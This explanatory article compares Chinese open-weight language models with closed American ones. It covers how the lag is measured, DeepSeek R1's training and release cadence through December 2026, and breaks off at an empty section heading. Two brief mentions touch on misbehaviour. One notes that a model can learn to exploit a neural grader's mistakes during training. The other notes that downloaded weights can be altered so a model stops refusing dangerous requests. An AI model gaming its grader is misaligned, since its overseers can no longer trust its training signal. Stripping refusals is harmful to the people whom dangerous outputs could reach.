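# Chinese open-weight AI models and how far they trail closed American systems

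## What open-weight models are and how their lag is measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. As of December 2026, the best publicly available models (the frontier) are closed and American, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese models reach a given level of performance some months after the American ones, and this delay is the lag. Evaluators disagree about its length, often for the same model in the same month, in good part because they measure it differently.

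### Weights, tokens and experts

These models are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network is in effect a very long calculation, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts every parameter to make the predictions slightly better. The resulting file of parameters is more or less the model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it.

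Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many large open-weight models reduce computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which a small router selects a few of the network's many parallel blocks, or experts, to process each token. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, according to the model table of the research institute Epoch AI. It needs about as much computation per token as a model a tenth of its size, but the machine still has to hold all 235 billion parameters in memory.

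A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer, which uses more computation per question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Older benchmarks mostly mark single answers, while many newer ones give an agent real software to repair and then check whether the repair works.

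People often use the term "open source" loosely for open-weight models. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) divides open models into open-weight and fully open ones, which have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as Apache or MIT. Epoch AI similarly separates models with unrestricted weights, such as the Chinese model GLM-5, from those whose weights have restrictions on their use, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Neither distinction depends on whether an outsider could rebuild the model. Under a stricter definition, an open-source model must come with its training code and its training data, or at least a full account of the data. The leading Chinese laboratories do not publish their training data.

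*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows the practical difference between open and closed models. The center's staff tested closed American models by sending questions to the companies' cloud services. They tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and running them on their own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can also modify the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

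### The laboratories

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. It makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family, which comes in many sizes. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes models under its own name.

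Comparisons with American systems nearly always use models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini). They include xAI's Grok less often. Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models until 2024, but outsiders can use its newer Muse Spark only as a service.

Alibaba has kept some of its Chinese models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and some open-weight models are American, including gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons produce the same result only while the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight model.

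### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose an open-weight model scores 150 on some scale today and the best closed model scores 158. If a closed model first reached 150 six months ago, the lag is six months. The forward-looking gap is the time open-weight models will need to reach 158, and it equals the lag only if both sides improve at the same speed. In this example, closed models gained eight points in six months, or 16 a year. If open-weight models gain 12 a year, they will need eight months to reach 158.

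In July 2026, scaling01 used trend lines through the scores of American and Chinese models to calculate the past lag and forecast the forward-looking gap. The lag was 6.1 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 counted from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview to selected partners, to the date when the Chinese trend line would reach that model's estimated score. That date was 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch, though uncertainty in the trend alone allowed anything from about nine months to fourteen. When scaling01 made the forecast in mid-July, the remaining wait was under eight months.

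Both numbers also depend on which ability is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about three months on its general index in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyberattack skills (October 2026).

### Where the clock starts and stops

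Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so scores rise in jumps, and an open-weight model almost never scores exactly the same as a closed one. Its measured lag therefore depends on which closed model it is compared with. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On scaling01's estimate of general ability, it fell between two OpenAI models, the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex of 5 February and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March. Counting from GPT-5.3-Codex overstates the lag at 5.3 months, while counting from GPT-5.4 Pro understates it at 4.4.

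The trend lines gave 6.1 months, which is outside that range. This can happen because a trend line smooths the follower's jumps as well as the leader's. If Kimi K3 was better than earlier Chinese models suggested it would be, the line barely reflects that. scaling01 concedes the point but still prefers the lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The lines seem right for measuring progress over years, but the two neighbouring releases give a more accurate lag for a single model.

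The measured lag also depends on whether a model counts as open-weight from its launch or only once its weights are public. Chinese laboratories sometimes offer a model as a paid service first and publish the weights later. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although nobody could download its weights yet. It scored 46 points, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The best models with weights already public scored 32, so the gap that day was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as open-weight and 26 if it is not.

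Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures the lag to that date from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score, Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier. Measuring to the date the service opened would shorten the lag by at least eight days. Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for the Moonshot model because he repeated the count on 3 December, and a lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The service date is better for judging what Moonshot can build, while the weights date is better for judging what strangers can download and alter.

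As Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a score privately well before the public date used to measure lag, so every lag in months leaves that time out. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the closed model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

### Weighted averages

Measuring lag this way requires a single score for each model, and there are two main ways to produce one. The simpler is a weighted average, such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Since October 2026, the index has combined nine benchmarks in four categories worth 25% each, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

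| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce the files that an office project calls for | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate routine work in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from a long document | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% |
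| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, without inventing any | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard expert questions | 10% |

On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. The benchmark has a weight of 10% in the index, so this 31-point difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models overall. At a weight of 20%, it would have accounted for about 6. scaling01, writing about an earlier version of the index, objects that people choose these weights by hand and that a point on an easy benchmark counts for as much as a point on a hard one. scaling01 considers the index a fair guide to everyday usefulness but a poor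 guide to general ability.

Artificial Analysis also replaces the benchmarks in its index as models master them, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from the summer of 2026 on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, scored 32 in October because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder.

### Fitted ability scores

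The other way is to estimate ability statistically, with a method called item response theory. It comes from educational testing, where two students may sit different exams and somebody still has to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied the idea to AI, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. It gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

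expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For a single task, the left-hand side is the chance of success. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model at ECI 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates these two models much better, but it also stops being useful sooner. Its expected score climbs from 20% to 80% within about 13 ECI points, against 35 for WeirdML, and once every model is close to 100%, its scores no longer distinguish them.

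A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks connect those benchmarks to a common scale, so a model does not need a result on every one, though Epoch AI requires at least four informative results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and on that scale about eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a fitted score, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* page describes as an item response theory estimate. Raschka used the index for his day counts because it stays on one scale over time.

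The ECI is fitted to benchmark scores, so it will overrate a model whose developer has tuned it to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI itself warns of some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones. If they do, the true lag is longer than the ECI shows. Because the index is a single number, a specialized model may also score low on it despite being excellent in its own field.

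CAISI leaves the slope out of the formula, so the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. The odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it) therefore differ between two models by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as in chess ratings. A 200-point lead means about 3.2 times the odds (the square root of ten).

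In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, each give or take about 28 points. This gap of about 200 points means that Claude's odds of solving a task are about 3.2 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, Claude should solve it about 76% of the time. Where DeepSeek's chance is 10%, Claude's is about 26%, and where DeepSeek's is 90%, Claude's is about 97%. The difference is large on tasks of middling difficulty and much smaller on easy ones, which is one reason two models can seem level on an old benchmark and far apart on a new one.

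This method still requires choosing weights. In that evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and a different choice of fields would have changed the scores.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or seven months

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier, evidently counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. His figure could be read to mean that Llama caught up with GPT-4o in ten weeks.

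In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models took seven months to match GPT-4o. They used four benchmarks of the period, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They rescaled each so that the best result counted as 100, then averaged them with equal weights. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. The first open-weight model they count as GPT-4o's equal is DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, which scored 94.1. Because that is slightly below GPT-4o's score, a stricter rule would have produced a longer lag.

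The scores come from different benchmarks, but both results could hold even on the same ones. Raschka starts from the open-weight model and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high. Llama only had to beat every closed model older than GPT-4o to get a lag of 71 days, even if it scored below GPT-4o itself. Cloutier and colleagues start from GPT-4o and look for the first open-weight model to equal it, which took seven months. Their figure is the better measure of how long OpenAI's lead lasted, and Raschka's is best read as a minimum for Llama's lag.

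Estimates of DeepSeek V3's lag also differ. The tracker in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It pairs DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, an older model than GPT-4o, for a lag of 9.8 months.

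## DeepSeek V3 and R1, December 2024 to May 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which started the race to build reasoning models. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. By another count, open-weight models took about 8.5 months to catch up with o1.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) told competitors in general terms how OpenAI had trained o1, but gave few details. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training reinforces the successful ones. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. OpenAI showed a few samples of the model's reasoning but did not describe the training algorithm or questions. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

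On 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) opened R1-Lite-Preview to users of its website. The model scored 52.5% on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It did worse than OpenAI's model on graduate-level science questions, some coding tasks and logic puzzles. DeepSeek promised open models "soon", so the 69-day lag applies to its online service, not to an open model.

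### The base model, V3

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it released in December 2024 and described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. In most of its layers, one shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight more for each token from a pool of 256, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

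Routers tend to overuse a few experts and leave others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for this during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus in the router's ranking, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

V3 also needs unusually little memory for long texts. To write each new token, a language model refers back to stored data about all the earlier ones. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, also from DeepLearning.AI. For 30,000 tokens of reasoning, V3 needs about 2 gigabytes and Llama more than 15.

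DeepSeek also saved computing time during training by doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. It kept higher precision for the most sensitive parts. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. To make up for the slower connections, its engineers had the chips exchange data and calculate at the same time.

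### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reports that V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Nearly all of them went into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek itself says that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, another SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They also say that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That amount is a fairer comparison for the $5.6 million than an American laboratory's whole budget.

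Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its figure for even the final training run. Epoch AI checked it using the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3, this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's chips could do this in 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed, so the claim is quite believable. Meta had used about twice as much computation for Llama 3 70B, a clearly weaker model, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better design.

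### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, from V3's base version without showing it any human examples of how to reason. They used questions whose answers a program can check, including 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to mark automatically. The training repeated this loop:

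1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. A separate reward encourages the right layout.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
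4. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Limits on the size of each change keep the process stable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, ignoring the layout reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. R1 depended so much on V3 because a weak base model would rarely have produced a right answer to reinforce.

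DeepSeek had introduced this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in earlier work. The more common method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves much memory and computation. Guo and colleagues also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes over a long training run.

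Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The rewards depended on the final answer and the layout, so DeepSeek hadn't directly trained the model to check its work. But R1-Zero was built on V3, whose training text already contained a lot of worked reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, which has been accused of copying, says it picked up those answers through ordinary web crawling.

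R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and was poor at tasks such as writing. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3's base version and trained it in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. Most of this material came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which V3 had tidied up.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
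3. They had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept only the correct answers. They then fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of these, plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Neural networks had to judge these, so the researchers used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, before the model could learn to exploit them.

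The four stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1.

Training R1 from V3 added 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour, according to a later version of the R1 paper. The original version gave no figure, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million. The published figure is well below that, but it leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the cost of V3 itself.

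### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
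| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| DROP | Questions about a passage of text | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

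Each model leads on five of the ten benchmarks, but R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 8 points on Aider Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's (2025) claim that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1" was therefore about right for mathematics and programming contests but overstated its factual knowledge. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, but the table includes five of them. Because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, Epoch AI suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself, R1 scored 69%, close to DeepSeek's own figure.

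### 130 days or 8.5 months

The lag is 130 days if R1 counts as the first open-weight model to match o1-preview. R1 scored much higher in mathematics, with 79.8% on the 2024 AIME against o1-preview's 44.6%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, OpenAI had reported 73.3% for o1-preview, slightly above R1's 71.5%, so one could reasonably argue that R1 had not caught up in science.

Cloutier and colleagues also start counting at o1-preview's release, but they stop only when an open-weight model reaches o1's average score across several benchmarks. For this period they chose harder tests than they had used for GPT-4o, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. R1's average was 12.1 points below o1's. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version, R1-0528, which scored 78 and came out on 28 May 2025, about 8.5 months after o1-preview.

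Both figures are correct because a model can match another in mathematics long before it matches the other's average score. The 130 days better measure how fast DeepSeek reproduced the new technique, and the 8.5 months how long o1 stayed ahead overall. The 8.5 months may be an overestimate, since Cloutier and colleagues call their reference model "o1" without specifying the version. If they tested the December version, the lag should be counted from December and is a little over five months.

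R1-0528 improved partly by reasoning for longer. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%, while its average reasoning length grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question, as PYMNTS reported in *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the update gained only two points, from 139 to 141, according to Epoch AI. By then OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an open-weight model that matched o1 was no longer at the frontier.

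### How far the example of R1 goes

R1 showed that a capable laboratory can reproduce a new kind of model within months, even when its inventor publishes little more than the general idea and the results. Google had also done this, releasing the reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1.

But DeepSeek had a long head start on everything except the reasoning. Epoch AI points out that it had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap base model. The 130 days are therefore weak evidence of how long a laboratory without a V3 would have needed. Patel and colleagues add that reasoning was a new field in which small amounts of computation still produced large gains. They expected followers to need more time once the leaders scaled up the method.

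Copying R1 was much easier than copying o1, because DeepSeek published its method and let users read the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also turned six smaller Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models just by fine-tuning them on R1's 800,000 training examples. By September 2025 other researchers were trying to extend R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding, as Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

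R1 did not show that DeepSeek could match American laboratories in practical work. However, Gibney cites a test of scientific data analysis on which R1 was among the best models at balancing ability with cost, so Cloutier and colleagues surely exaggerate when they claim that "no one" used it for anything economically valuable. R1 was also very popular. According to Patel and colleagues, by late January 2025 DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini, and its success had briefly shaken the stock market.

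Still, R1 was poorly suited to the coding work that businesses later paid for. It could not use tools such as a search engine. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and they report that R1 was not much better at it than V3. SemiAnalysis notes in *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* that DeepSeek's own service also limited the model to 64,000 tokens at a time, too few for many large programs. R1-0528 added function calling, which lets a model use outside tools.

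### Llama 4

By the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues considered DeepSeek the best open-weight laboratory, ahead of Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta could have retaken the lead in April with Llama 4, but the models disappointed. Cloutier and colleagues write that one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, "squashed" the momentum that R1 had given open models. In May, a DeepSeek update finally matched o1 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. Since then, most of the leading open-weight models have been Chinese.

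## How often new Chinese models appear, from 2025 to December 2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, a new model became the best open-weight model about every 52 days. All of these models were Chinese, and nearly every one came from a different laboratory than the model it replaced. The table lists the main Chinese releases from April 2025, including one that is still closed. B stands for billion, T for trillion, and a dash for an unconfirmed detail.

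| Model | Laboratory | Service opened | Weights published | Parameters (total / active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | Same day | 235B / 22B | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 11 July 2025 | Same day | 1T / 32B | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 July 2025 | Same day | 355B / 32B | MIT |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 27 October 2025 | Same day | 230B / 10B | MIT |
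| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 1T / 32B | Modified MIT |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | Same day | 671B / 37B | MIT |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 22 December 2025 | Same day | 355B / 32B | MIT |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | Same day | 1T / 32B | Modified MIT |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 12 February 2026 | Same day | 744B / 40B | MIT |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | About 20 April 2026 | April 2026 | 1T / 32B | Modified MIT |
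| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1T / 42B | Permissive |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | Same day | 1.6T / 49B | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | About 16 June 2026 | June 2026 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | Late July 2026 | 2.8T / – | – |
| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | 19 July 2026 (preview) | – | 2.4T / – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By 21 August 2026 | – | – | – |
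| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | By late October 2026 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | About 3T / – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November 2026 | Closed | – | – |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 3 December 2026 | Promised | 2.74T / 66B | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 4 December 2026 | Same day | 35B / 3.8B | Apache 2.0 |

The dates for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are estimates. Cloutier and colleagues place Kimi K2.6 at 4.8 months after Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, and yaroslavvb places GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March 2026.

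The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and sell a model. Moonshot's modified licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

Until the spring of 2026, the labs usually published the weights on launch day. Since then, some have opened the paid service first. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch. MiniMax plans to release M4's weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

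### Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking was strong evidence that China had more than one exceptional laboratory, which had not been clear after R1. Moonshot built it by training Kimi K2, its general model from July 2025, to reason and use tools. Moonshot said the new model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without help, whereas R1 could not use a search engine.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher, with 68. The previous best open-weight model, MiniMax-M2, had scored 61 and had been out for just ten days.

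Second place made Moonshot look closer to the leaders than it was. GPT-5 had come out three months earlier, on 7 August, and Moonshot had still not quite matched it. The one-point difference did not last, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Moonshot had released its model just before the leaders' next releases, when a follower looks closest.

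Kimi K2 Thinking also had weaknesses that its overall score did not reflect. On a test of factual knowledge, it made up an answer 74% of the time when it could not give the right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It also could not read images. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, released about two and a half months later, was the first leading open-weight model that could.

Even so, a second laboratory had come within a point of the best American model, and others were following. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo model in 2025. Within a year, MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached OpenRouter's top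 three in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Gul argues that with so many competitors, China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of its laboratories fell behind, and the record of the following year supports this.

### How long a leader lasts

| Best open-weight model | Laboratory | Took the lead | Days until the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 46 |
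| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 22 December 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 12 February 2026 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | About 20 April 2026 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | About 16 June 2026 | About 40 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Late July 2026 | About 100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | Still leading on 3 December |

The lead changed seven times in 363 days, an average of once every 52 days. Moonshot and Z.ai took turns in the lead for the first six changes, although Kimi K2.6 shared its lead. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported it level with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 points on 30 April 2026. Kimi K3 may also have led for less than the 100 days counted here, because by late October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any model with public weights, either alone or tied. If it had overtaken Kimi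 K3, the lead changed eight times, an average of once every 45 days.

The list of leaders also depends on the version of the index. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored two points less than Kimi K2.6 and so never led. But when yaroslavvb rescored every model on a later version, 4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat all earlier open-weight models. On the April 2026 index, the best open-weight model from a year earlier was an update of DeepSeek V3, which did no extended reasoning, rather than R1. By then the index included many tasks for agents, and R1 probably scored lower because it could not use tools.

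Cloutier and colleagues calculated the average time between releases of leading closed models in three eras. It was 213 days in the early years of scaling up models, 120 days in the era of reasoning models, and 51 days in the era of agents, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5. The last era overlaps with most of the table above, and its average is almost the same as the 52 days for open-weight models. The two counts differ somewhat, since theirs covers OpenAI and Anthropic releases, while the table includes only models that took the lead.

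Chinese laboratories are therefore not catching up simply by releasing models more often. If both sides improve about every seven weeks, the lag shrinks only if the open-weight models improve by more each time. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) believed in February that they were not doing so and that the lag was holding at about six months. He builds open models himself, and observed that every four to six months a new one prompts people to say the gap has never been smaller. By the count above, the lead changes two or three times as often.

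Chinese laboratories release models this often partly because they reuse a lot of work. Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 each have a trillion parameters and use 32 billion of them per token. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot took the lead five times in a year with only two basic network sizes. Chinese laboratories also build on one another's published methods. Lambert considers this a real advantage over Silicon Valley, where ideas spread mostly through private conversations between friends.

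Most releases never lead at all. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked up to 17 June 2026, only 23 set a record.

MiniMax M4 may be the next leading open-weight model. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that M4 was the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks in MiniMax's own comparison, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on the other three. Some of these comparisons are uneven. On one coding benchmark, an automatic grader scored M4, while people had voted on its rivals. One of MiniMax's own models graded two of the finance benchmarks. M4 still trails the best closed models by a wide margin on some coding tests. On FrontierCode, it scored 33.0, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8.

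### Why the laboratories publish weights

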